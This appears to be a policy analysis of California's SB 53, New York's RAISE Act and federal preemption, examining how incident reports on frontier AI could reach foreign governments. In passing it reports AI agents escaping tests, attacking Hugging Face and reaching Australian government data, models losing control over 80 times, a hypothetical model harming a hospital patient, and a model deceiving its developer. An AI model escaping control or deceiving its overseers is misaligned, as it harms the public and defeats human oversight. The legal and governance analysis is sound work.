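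Suppose that on 1 February 2027, a large developer in San Francisco discovers that a model has escaped from a test and disrupted the computers of a hospital in Ottawa, injuring a patient. The developer must report the incident because it has lost control of a frontier model and a person has been hurt.

| Date | What the laws require | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2027 | Disclosure within 24 hours, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate police or public safety agency |
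| 4 February 2027 | Report within 72 hours, if the RAISE Act covers a model under test in California | The new office in New York |
| 16 February 2027 | Report within 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| January 2028 | Annual summary of incidents, anonymised and combined | California's legislature and governor, and probably the public |

The California report would be short. It must give the date of the event, the reason it qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether the company was using the model internally. The state keeps the report confidential because SB 53 exempts it from the California Public Records Act, which lets people request official documents.

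Officials in Ottawa would know about the attack on a hospital in their city, but they might not know that an American AI model had carried it out. SB 53 doesn't require California or the company to tell them. An official in London would have no reason to check whether British hospitals running the same software were exposed. Eleven months later, both could look through California's annual summary for an unnamed incident that might be the Ottawa attack.

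The 24-hour rule contains one possible exception. It refers to an authority "with jurisdiction" that suits the nature of the incident, and does not require the authority to be American. If patients in Ottawa were still in danger, the Ottawa police would fit that description well. But the developer could probably satisfy the rule by calling the FBI.

If nobody is hurt, as at Hugging Face, no deadline applies. The escape might then appear in a quarterly summary that stays within California's state government, or the developer might disclose it voluntarily. OpenAI published an account in July, and a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had spoken to law enforcement and other authorities. According to KQED, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed such escapes by then, but others may have had escapes they did not disclose.

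### Can the states pass reports to foreign authorities?

SB 53 lets the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services send incident reports, and reports from whistleblowers, to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. It neither lists foreign authorities nor forbids sharing with them, but a cautious California official would presumably refuse to do so. Courts often treat a list of permitted recipients as complete, so the argument that this list only gives examples looks weak. Even when the recipient is on the list, officials must carefully consider trade secrets and national security before sending a report.

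What a foreign government gets from New York's law may depend on the rules the new office writes about the reports it receives. A foreign government would do well to ask about those rules while they are still open to comment.

The US federal government could pass on what it gets from California, for example through the Five Eyes channels that Britain and Canada already use for sensitive reports. The foreign government would then depend on federal goodwill again, which it was trying to avoid. The developer could also inform the Canadian government directly, since SB 53 doesn't prohibit this. California's legislature could solve much of the problem by extending the list to the governments of countries where an incident caused harm. The amendment would be short, but it might face a constitutional challenge.

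A foreign government can more easily give information to California than get it from the state. The Office of Emergency Services must accept incident reports from any "member of the public", and SB 53 does not explicitly require that person to live in California. An AISI researcher who discovered that a model had deceived its developer could file a report. The office may review reports from the public but does not have to.

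### Does one state's law set a worldwide standard?

Newsom's phrase about policy "beyond our borders" has some basis, because AI developers, like the carmakers that made a deal with California in 2019, have reason to keep one standard for every market. Most of what a framework describes happens before the sale, when the company tests the model for dangerous abilities, trains it to refuse certain requests and guards its weights. Weights stolen in one country can do damage in any other. A company that promised more safety to Californians than to Canadians would also have to defend the difference in public, because its promises are published online. According to Jackson (2025), in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*, the expert group whose 2025 report led to SB 53 made the related argument that aligned standards across jurisdictions reduce the burden on developers.

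The public part of SB 53 extends to other countries without any diplomacy. A large developer's framework has to apply to all of its frontier models, wherever the customers live. A company that violates its framework while serving hospitals in Kenya has still violated California law.

SB 53 has had less effect on how other governments define harm. Gomez and colleagues (2026) found that SB 53 and the EU AI Act define reportable harm differently. If a terrorist used a frontier model to plan a chemical attack that killed ten people and injured nobody else, then on the natural reading of the two laws, the developer would have to report it to the EU but not to California. The EU Act's definition of a serious incident includes a single death, if an AI system led to it directly or indirectly. It also includes serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of laws that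 protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Under SB 53, the attack would fall short of the 50 victims that make a risk catastrophic, and it would not involve the developer losing control of the model or anyone stealing its weights.

The two systems cannot easily share incident reports either. SB 53 lets California accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own, but not compliance with a foreign rule, however strict. A developer that has fully reported an incident to the European Commission must therefore still report it in California. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compared state bills with the EU Act and other approaches up to June 2026, found that governments were moving towards a rough consensus but disagreed on key definitions and scope. It warned that such details have often blocked legislation.

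The other way a law can spread is for other legislatures to copy it, and the best evidence of this is American. New York based its law on California's text, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, credits SB 53 with inspiring the laws of both New York and Illinois. The study predicts that other countries will face many of the same practical questions. This is a long way from a worldwide standard. A foreign government can rely on seeing the same framework as Californians do, but it needs a law of its own if it wants to be told about smaller disasters than California's law covers.

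### The first year of SB 53

Singer and colleagues present the law as a way to produce evidence. Companies know most about their own models, so the state trusts them to design safety practices and disclose their reasoning, while public bodies check the claims. They conclude that California still has to strengthen independent evaluation and ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents. The study is useful support for the law's basic design, but some of its contributors have since joined organizations with an interest in the outcome. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is now at Anthropic, the adviser Dean Ball is at OpenAI, and Michael Chen works for the Office of Emergency Services.

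The first public accusation came quickly, in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a private watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released its GPT-5.3-Codex model without following its own safety framework (Fortune, 2026). The group has no power to enforce SB 53.

The Hugging Face attack brought in officials with more power. In August, 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the company in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and gave scant answers to subpoenas.

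The complaint's first page cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which covers conduct that harms a community. Both are much older than SB 53. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants injunctions, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The injunctions matter most because they could change how OpenAI tests its models, whereas SB 53 provides only for a civil penalty. No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI told CBS News that the suit seemed to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

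For foreign governments, the complaint may be the most informative document California has produced on frontier AI. It says OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though most of these incidents may not have been attacks on anyone. The complaint also covers the agents' access to Australian government data, which IBTimes UK dates to June 2026. Australian officials could read the complaint the day it was filed, whereas an incident report under SB 53 would have stayed confidential.

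This history supports the critics who consider disclosure too weak. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compared SB 53 with a set of principles for AI governance and found only partial or vague alignment. Its main criticism is that the law collects companies' statements of intention, while safety depends on demonstrated abilities, verified compliance and institutions that can do the checking. The vetoed SB 1047 would have scored higher because it included mandatory audits and a power to prohibit some releases. This result depends largely on the choice of principles, since a law built around disclosure will do badly against a list that requires verification. But the events of 2026 support the same criticism. California learned about the 80 losses of control because its Attorney General was investigating, and SB 53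 did not require the company to report them unprompted.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told KQED that he still considers SB 53 strong and that the work is unfinished. Defenders can also argue that the law lets prosecutors compare a company's conduct with its published promises. Bonta makes a similar comparison when he alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, though he is suing under other laws.

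### Audits, and what California may add

The later laws try to add verification. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits starting in 2030, but the final text omits them. Illinois's SB 315 does require annual independent audits of compliance, starting in 2028, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. These audits check whether a company follows its own framework, so a company with a weak framework can still pass.

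California enacted two laws in 2026 that prepare for AI auditing but do not require frontier developers to be audited. SB 813 creates a system for independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that assess AI models for safety. AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity. A foreign testing institute could use the register to see which auditors California regards as independent.

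In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Newsom also ordered state agencies to recommend stronger rules. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the resulting proposal on 18 November. The legislature would still have to pass it. The state would set baseline safety standards itself, and companies would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

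CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that companies would have 48 hours to report critical incidents and would have to report more kinds of them. The state would license auditors and might assign them to companies, because auditors that a company chooses are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with it, as Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, told a California Senate hearing. Developers would also disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research.

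The proposed emergency power goes furthest. State officials could order a company to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Turkish agency Anadolu. The order would take effect immediately, but the company could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger, and lift the order once the danger had passed.

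Under these proposals, OpenAI would probably have had to tell California about the Hugging Face case within 48 hours of discovering what its models had done, because Newsom's order asked specifically for rules that cover such loss-of-control incidents. Licensed auditors would also give state regulators their unredacted findings, which is close to what a foreign government would want from model access. But Britain or Canada would see neither the incident report nor the audit unless the legislature also allowed California to share them.

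A California shutdown order could affect other countries. If a company could comply only by switching a model off everywhere, a London hospital that relied on it would lose access because of a decision by officials who are not accountable to British patients. Allied governments therefore have good reason to ask now, before the bill is written, for advance warning of any shutdown. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority. Congress could still override any resulting state law with a federal one.

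## What may a state agree with a foreign government, and what have states signed?

If California's legislature allowed the state to send incident reports to the Canadian or British government, the next obstacle would be Article I, Section 10 of the US Constitution. One clause bars states from entering into any "Treaty, Alliance, or Confederation", and Congress cannot waive that ban. Another, known as the Compact Clause, bars states from making an "Agreement or Compact" with a foreign power without Congress's consent.

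The Constitution doesn't explain how a treaty differs from an agreement. James Madison thought the distinction too obvious to need comment, but within a generation lawyers no longer understood it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Constitutional Limits on States' Power over Foreign Affairs* (2022). The Supreme Court has said that the Confederacy broke the Constitution's ban on alliances, but has offered little other guidance.

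In practice, states seldom ask Congress for consent. Opinio Juris' *The Elusive Foreign Compact* (2009), which introduces an essay by the law professor Duncan Hollis, reports that Congress had approved only a handful of foreign compacts, although states had made hundreds of agreements with foreign governments. Hollis attributes this largely to the Supreme Court, which has greatly narrowed the range of agreements that need Congress's consent.

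### From "every agreement" to a few

The broadest reading of the Compact Clause comes from *Holmes v. Jennison* (1840). George Holmes, a resident of Quebec, was wanted there for murder, and the governor of Vermont ordered his arrest and return. The United States then had no extradition treaty with Britain, which ruled Quebec. Chief Justice Roger Taney and three other justices concluded that the governor had made an agreement with the Canadian authorities and should have asked Congress. Taney thought the clause covered "every agreement, written or verbal, formal or informal". On that view, a phone call in which California and AISI agreed to exchange documents might need a vote in Congress. But the court split evenly, so Taney's opinion never became binding law.

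In *Virginia v. Tennessee* (1893), a boundary dispute, the Supreme Court adopted a much narrower reading, under which a state needs Congress's consent only if an agreement could increase the states' political power at the expense of the federal government. In 1978 the court made the test more specific by asking whether an agreement gave states powers they would otherwise lack, whether they had handed sovereign power to an outside body, and whether each state could leave at any time. In 1985 it described four typical signs of a compact, and those signs became central to California's dispute over its carbon market.

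These later cases all concerned agreements between American states. The Supreme Court has never said whether the same tests apply to agreements with foreign governments, though the Congressional Research Service finds that most legal authority favours applying them. In 1917 a North Dakota court applied them to a drainage agreement with Manitoba, and in 1989 a California court applied them to a programme that returned children to Mexico. The Supreme Court could still return to Taney's view if it preferred the literal wording.

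### When a state gets in the way of foreign policy

A state also has to avoid intruding on federal foreign policy, even when it has signed no agreement. In *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968), heirs in East Germany wanted to inherit the property of an Oregon resident who had died without a will. Oregon law allowed this only if their country gave Americans similar rights. The law contradicted no treaty or federal statute, and the federal government told the Supreme Court that the law did not interfere with its foreign policy. The court still struck the law down because it led local judges to pass judgement on communist governments. Lawyers disagree about how far the decision reaches, but appeal courts still apply it. The decision could be used against California if, for example, state officials shared AI reports only with countries whose political systems they approved of.

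*Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000) concerned a Massachusetts law that restricted state contracts with companies doing business in Burma. Three months after the law took effect, Congress passed its own sanctions and let the President adjust or lift them. The Supreme Court held that the federal law displaced the state's, even though both governments wanted Burma to respect human rights. The President could not waive the Massachusetts restrictions, so he could not offer Burma full access to the American economy in return for reform.

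California lost a similar case, *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003). It had required insurers to disclose information about life insurance policies from the Nazi era, which Holocaust survivors and their heirs wanted for lawsuits. The United States and Germany had agreed to send such claims to an international commission instead, and the Supreme Court held that California's law obstructed that policy. The law only made companies disclose information, much as SB 53 does, so an AI disclosure law could also be struck down if it works against an agreement the President has made with another country.

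### The carbon market with Quebec

*United States v. California* is the fullest modern test of a state's agreement with a foreign government. Since January 2014, California and Quebec have accepted each other's emission permits, so a refinery near Los Angeles can meet its obligations in California with a permit from Quebec. The two governments also hold joint auctions, and the 21 held by early 2020 had earned California about $12 billion. A non-profit company, Western Climate Initiative, Inc., hosts the auctions and keeps track of the permits.

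Ontario joined in January 2018, but its incoming premier, Doug Ford, announced in June that he would cancel the province's market. Ontario left without notice, although the three governments had promised to try to give each other a year's notice.

 

The Trump administration sued in October 2019, three months after California announced its deal with the carmakers. In its complaint, quoted in the Climate Litigation Database's *United States v. California*, the administration objected to states that "conduct their own foreign policy to advance their own narrow interests". Federal lawyers argued that the link was either a forbidden treaty or a compact that lacked Congress's consent. They also claimed that it intruded on federal power over foreign affairs and foreign commerce, but later dropped the commerce claim.

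Judge William Shubb of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected the treaty and compact claims in his *Memorandum and Order* (March 2020). He followed the 1893 case in taking "treaty" to mean a political arrangement such as a military alliance, shared government or a transfer of sovereignty. The Quebec agreement was far from any of these, because each side kept its own emission targets and laws. Federal lawyers cited the Supreme Court's 2007 remark that Massachusetts "cannot negotiate an emissions treaty with China or India". Shubb called this a stray comment because no treaty had been at issue in that case.

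He then looked for the four signs of a compact and found none of them.

| Sign of a compact | What Shubb found |
|---|---|
| The agreement works only if both sides act | California's market could run without Quebec's |
| It is limited to a region | Governments elsewhere could join |
| A joint body has regulatory power | The joint company gave only technical and administrative help |
| Neither side can change or end it alone | California had changed its rules more than five times without consulting Quebec |

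The last finding is the most surprising, because the agreement stated that ending it required everyone's written consent. Shubb gave more weight to California's continued ability to repeal its own regulations and to Ontario's departure. Federal lawyers argued that California could not realistically leave because so much money was involved, but Shubb held that the practical cost of leaving was irrelevant. The agreement also gave California no new power, since a state may regulate pollution anyway.

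The foreign affairs claim was closer. In the same court's *Memorandum and Order* of July 2020, Shubb agreed with the federal government that California had gone beyond a state's traditional responsibilities by creating an international carbon market under a law openly intended to encourage other countries to act. But federal lawyers also had to show that the link intruded on the President's power over foreign affairs, and they had no concrete evidence that it did. In the Burma case, American allies had protested, and Japan and the EU had brought complaints at the World Trade Organization, but nothing similar had happened over Quebec. Shubb accepted that other countries might one day prefer to negotiate with California, but he would not strike down the programme because of that possibility.

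Shubb also rejected the argument that the link conflicted with Trump's withdrawal from the Paris Agreement. Trump had said he wanted to negotiate a better deal, and Shubb held that an intention to negotiate is not yet a policy that can displace state law.

The federal government appealed in September 2020, but the Biden administration dropped the appeal the following April (Mindock, 2021, *Biden Admin. Drops Challenge To Calif.'s Cap-And-Trade Deal*). The appeal court therefore never ruled, and a district court's decision does not bind other judges. If the Supreme Court had struck down the link, hundreds of other agreements could have come into doubt, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *California's Cap-and-Trade Agreement with Quebec*.

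The outcome is encouraging for foreign governments, but the Quebec agreement survived largely because California could withdraw from it. The more firmly a state commits itself to a foreign partner, the more likely a court is to strike down the commitment.

### Three possible AI agreements

**Exchanging public frameworks.** Under current law, California and Britain could safely agree to exchange the safety documents that AI developers publish and meet twice a year to compare them. California would gain no new power, create no joint regulator and be free to stop at any time. Only Taney's 1840 reading would put the agreement in doubt, and it would also threaten many ordinary agreements on trade and tourism.

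Britain can already download the documents, so it would gain little from them. The meetings could be more useful, because AISI's researchers could explain which tests a framework leaves out, and California's officials could use that knowledge when they recommend changes to the law.

**Sharing confidential incident reports.** SB 53's list of permitted recipients includes no foreign authority. Even if California's legislature removed that obstacle, it is doubtful whether the state may legally agree with Canada that each will warn the other about incidents such as the imagined attack on an Ottawa hospital.

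The agreement would probably pass the Compact Clause tests if either side could leave. The Quebec agreement offers some support. It required the parties to keep exchanged information confidential even after the agreement ended, and Shubb described that provision without objecting to it, though he did not rule on it separately. California could also argue that warnings from Canada protect Californians, which is ordinary public safety work.

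The greater danger is a conflict with federal foreign policy. An incident report might describe a weakness in a model that a hostile intelligence service could exploit, which would give federal lawyers the concrete evidence they lacked in the Quebec case. The federal government could also make its own agreement with Canada and route all incident reports through a federal agency. A separate Californian channel would then be hard to defend under *Garamendi*. General speeches against global AI governance are a weaker basis for a challenge, because Judge Shubb required a clear and definite policy.

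Careful drafting would improve California's chances. The law could allow but not require officials to share reports, exclude classified or export-controlled details, and have officials send the federal government a copy. Stating that the law's purpose is to protect Californians would also help. Shubb dismissed governors' speeches as political hyperbole, but he treated the stated aim of influencing other countries as a point against the carbon programme.

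**Promising to block a model.** If California promised Britain that it would stop the release of any model AISI judged too dangerous, a court would very likely strike the promise down. If the promise were binding, California could not withdraw freely and would have given a foreign agency control over one of its powers. The President could also no longer offer other countries access to a blocked model on his own terms, which resembles the problem with the Massachusetts sanctions on Burma. Congress could in theory consent to such a compact, but its consent would not make the agreement valid if a court considered it a treaty.

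California also has no general power to block a release unless its legislature adopts the shutdown authority its governor proposed. No governor can promise a foreign government that the legislature will do so.

A better way for California to get much of the same result would be to pass its own shutdown law, make its own decisions under it, and accept evidence from anyone, including AISI. Britain would have no right to insist on a shutdown, but it could still use its findings to persuade the officials who decide. A company might challenge the law on other grounds, but it could not argue that California had made a forbidden agreement.

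### What states have signed so far

No US state appears to have signed a public agreement with a foreign government on frontier AI safety. A state could have signed one without announcing it, because states publicise little of their dealings with foreign governments. Some members of Congress have proposed that the State Department keep a database of such dealings, according to the Congressional Research Service. The known agreements mostly concern trade and climate.

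Britain has been among the most active partners. Its energy secretary, Ed Miliband, signed an MOU with Newsom in February 2026. The Independent's *Britain strengthens ties with California* described it as Britain's twelfth with a US state. Earlier partners included Washington and Florida, so Britain has dealt with states led by both parties. The California MOU covers investment in clean energy, links between research institutions, nature conservation and preparation for extreme weather, but it does not appear to cover AI safety.

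The signing coincided with an announcement that the British company Octopus Energy would invest about $1 billion in California, according to Davis Vanguard's *Newsom Signs MOU with UK for Sustainable Development and Clean Tech* (2026). The MOU may not have caused the investment, since a company can invest in the state without one. At the UN climate conference in Brazil the previous November, California had also signed MOUs with Chile on methane, Colombia on deforestation and Nigeria on low-emission transport.

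The MOU with Spain, from September 2026, is similar. Governor Newsom signed it with Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez and listed batteries, carbon markets, methane and climate resilience among its subjects, but not AI. It is too recent to have produced much.

Denmark's agreement comes closest to covering AI. Newsom signed it on 22 August 2025, and the Governor of California's *California and Denmark sign new partnership on climate, technology efforts* (2025) linked it to the responsible use of emerging technology. The agreement (California and Denmark, 2025) provides for dialogues on "technology governance, digital safety, cybersecurity practices" and annual meetings of senior representatives. Officials could discuss frontier models in these dialogues without signing anything new. But the agreement focuses largely on green energy, according to KQED's *California and Denmark Sign 'Comprehensive'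 Agreement on Climate and Tech*, and no joint work on AI safety is publicly known.

### Regulators and diplomats

Regulators can also cooperate without involving a governor or a foreign minister. The California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the state's data protection law, has signed declarations of cooperation with its counterparts in France, South Korea and Britain. These provide for activities such as joint research, shared expertise and regular contact. The agency also has rules on automated decisions about people, so the cooperation touches on AI, but not on models that might help someone build a weapon. The public results of the cooperation are mainly exchanges between officials, not joint cases against companies.

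These agreements are a useful model because California's privacy law expressly directs the state's privacy agency to cooperate with data protection authorities in other countries. SB 53, the state's AI law, has no similar provision for the Office of Emergency Services. Adding one sentence to SB 53 could give that office a mandate to talk to AISI or the European Commission.

The EU has had an office in San Francisco since 2022. Its diplomats can discuss European technology law, including the AI Act, with developers and state officials without an agreement with California. This gives Brussels early contact with both groups, but the office has no power to inspect a model or demand an incident report. It is not known to have produced a joint AI safety programme with California.

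### Joining an international network without Washington

States have been more ambitious in public health. The United States completed its withdrawal from the World Health Organization (WHO) on 22 January 2026. The next day, Newsom announced that California would join the WHO's Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network, as Health Policy Watch's *WHO Welcomes US States to Its Global Disease Outbreaks Network* reported. Illinois followed in early February. Washington State has also joined, and so has Hawaii's health department, according to the Hawaiʻi Department of Health's *DOH Joins Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network* (2026). Colorado announced in February that it would apply.

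States could join the network because its members are technical institutions, not countries. Its more than 360 members send staff and resources to places with outbreaks, according to Arab News' *California joins UN health network following US departure from WHO* (2026). The Illinois Department of Public Health expects direct access to international alerts and expertise, according to its *Illinois Joins the World Health Organization's Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network* (2026). Membership does not give a state a vote in the WHO itself, and there is little public evidence yet of what states have done with their membership.

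The network's design could be copied for AI safety, which the network itself does not cover. The international network of AI testing institutes consists of national bodies, so California has no obvious way to join. If its members created a technical group for incident alerts and opened it to any competent public body, a state agency could join without claiming to represent the United States. Such a group would fit the Compact Clause best if members could leave freely and the group could not give them orders. Sharing confidential reports through it would still carry the risks described above.

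### Why a foreign government may hesitate

An agreement with a state may anger the federal government. Within hours of the British MOU, Trump called it "inappropriate" for Newsom to make such agreements and for Britain to deal with him (E&E News, *Trump derides Newsom and calls his UK deal 'inappropriate'*). Miliband stood by the agreement and said Britain would work with a range of partners in its own interest (Shankleman 2026, *Miliband Stands by Newsom Climate Deal After Trump Backlash*). No specific retaliation is publicly known.

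An agreement on AI could provoke a stronger reaction than one on wind farms. Britain depends on the United States for intelligence and defence, and would not want to risk either for a few incident reports from California. Newsom is a likely presidential candidate in 2028, and shortly before signing the British MOU he told an audience in Munich that Trump was "temporary". A foreign government that signs with him may seem to be taking sides in American politics. It could reduce that risk by offering the same terms to Republican states, as Britain has done on trade.

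The legal uncertainty also matters, because a federal judge could suspend an incident-sharing agreement that a government had spent a year negotiating, and Congress could restrict such agreements by law. Some governments may worry about the precedent, since Canada and Spain would not welcome the US government making its own arrangements with Alberta or Catalonia.

California may also have little to offer in return. It has no equivalent of AISI, with its own staff to test frontier models. CalMatters points out that SB 53 sets a high bar for incident reports, so the state may hold little information that a foreign government wants. California consulted four outside experts, including a former adviser to the US AI Safety Institute, to prepare its November recommendations. That was sensible, but a foreign partner needs permanent officials who can read a technical report at short notice and answer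 questions about it.

Britain might therefore teach California more than it learns at first. That could still be worthwhile for Britain, because California can put legal duties on developers that AISI cannot. If British researchers help the state write better testing rules, British users of the same models also benefit. But Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so an interested government would be wise to build ties with the agencies and the legislature as well as the governor.

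## Can Washington override the state laws?

A foreign government gains little from ties with California or New York officials if the laws they enforce are overridden. Article VI of the US Constitution makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties the "supreme Law of the Land", so a valid federal statute overrides a state law that contradicts it. Lawyers call this preemption, and it takes three main forms.

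### How federal law displaces state law

In express preemption, Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate a certain subject. For example, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that has not passed, would stop states from imposing new requirements on AI developers to report safety incidents. If it became law, a judge deciding whether California could still enforce its reporting rule would mainly have to interpret that clause.

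Conflict preemption applies even without such a clause, when nobody could obey both laws or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve, as the Massachusetts sanctions on Burma did. For example, a federal statute might require developers to keep a newly discovered weakness in a model secret until they have repaired it, while a state law requires them to publish it within a week. A developer that needed a month for the repair could not obey both laws, and the federal one would prevail.

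In field preemption, Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that courts conclude it left no room for state rules, even those that agree with the federal ones. Nuclear safety is the usual example. If Congress gave one federal agency complete control over who may train a frontier model, a court could strike down a Californian training licence even if California required the same tests as the agency.

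Each form of preemption depends on federal law, and Congress has passed no general statute on frontier AI safety. An executive order can't fill that gap, because it is an instruction from the President to federal agencies and Article VI does not mention it. President George W. Bush told state courts to review the cases of certain Mexican prisoners, as the International Court of Justice had required. Texas refused, and in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court held that the President could not by himself make the international ruling binding domestic law. A President can do more when Congress has given him the power, or when he makes an agreement with another country, as California's insurance case showed. Federal agencies can also override state law by regulation, but only within the powers Congress has granted them.

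### From the moratorium to the FTC

Republicans first tried to override state AI laws by statute. In 2025 they put a ten-year moratorium on those laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill, a large budget package. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, forced a vote on the moratorium, and on 1 July the Senate removed it by 99 to 1.

Republican leaders tried again that November to block state enforcement of AI laws (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (Common Dreams, 2025) reports that House Majority Leader Steve Scalise wanted to add a ban to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, and that Trump urged Republicans to do it there or in a separate bill. This attempt failed too (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion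 Draft*, 2026).

Trump then acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the Attorney General to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for whatever part of a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme is not spent on building networks. Neither measure voids any state law, because the task force has to persuade a judge and a state can keep its law if it gives up the money. The funding condition is also open to challenge, because a President needs authority from Congress to add new terms to a grant. In March 2026 six Democratic senators introduced a bill to repeal the order, according to Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump's AI Moratorium* (2026).

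Political pressure had a quicker effect in Utah. A Republican legislator, Doug Fiefia, had proposed a law that would make large frontier developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then defeated a sitting senator in the June primary with 69.5% of the vote, and he plans to reintroduce the proposal.

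On 20 March the White House published a framework for legislation, asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and warning against a "patchwork of conflicting state laws". The framework has no legal force unless Congress acts on it. Governor Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act a week later.

The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI also sued over Colorado's AI Act of 2024, a broader law than SB 53. No court had ruled by 14 May, when Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group that opposes the federal efforts, said the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have encouraged the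 rewrite, but they created no precedent that the Justice Department could use against California.

On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Under it, a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The statement was still a proposal in late November. Even if adopted, it would only explain how the FTC interprets the law, and courts wouldn't have to agree. The FTC's theory also fits SB 53 poorly. Trump's order had asked the agency to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers. SB 53 requires companies to disclose how they manage risk and doesn't regulate the models' answers.

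Federal pressure without a statute has therefore probably weakened or stopped laws in two states, but it didn't stop New York. Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, also signed a broad AI law in 2026 over the tech industry's objections. California has less reason than a smaller state to give in, but a foreign government that hopes for frontier laws in many states should expect some to fail under this pressure.

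### A three-year freeze in exchange for federal rules

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Four more members, two from each party, joined them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate what happens once a model is in use and enforce laws that apply to everyone, according to Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026).

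DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) found the wording broad enough to displace the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Trahan's office also named a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

In return, developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have to publish frontier AI frameworks and undergo audits by licensed auditors every six months. The draft also provided for incident reporting and whistleblower protection, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It would write into law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that already tests models with companies' consent, and give it $300 million over three years. The transparency and audit duties would expire with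 the freeze on state laws unless Congress renewed them.

The expiry date made the bargain easier to accept than a ten-year ban, but it did not win over the states. In June, 203 state legislators from 42 states wrote to oppose the freeze, warning that the industry would "weaponize" it in court against other state laws. The co-chairs of a House commission on AI rejected the draft as a basis for discussion.

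The sponsors split the draft into separate bills. The part on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. In the July text, the ban on state rules has no three-year limit and would last until Congress repealed it. Speakers still attribute a three-year limit to the bill. For example, Fiefia told a Washington audience in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

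### What the FRONTIER Act would take from the states

Section 9 of the bill forbids states to adopt or enforce any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers on three subjects:

- transparency, meaning what a developer must disclose to a state, the public or anyone else about catastrophic risks and its tests for them;
- outside checks, including audits, certification and any duty to open a model or its weights to an assessor;
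- incident reporting, meaning what a developer must report about safety failures to any state, regulator or "other governmental entity".

These subjects cover most of SB 53, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. Because the clause also covers duties to report to an "other governmental entity", California could not require a developer to warn the Canadian government about an attack on an Ottawa hospital.

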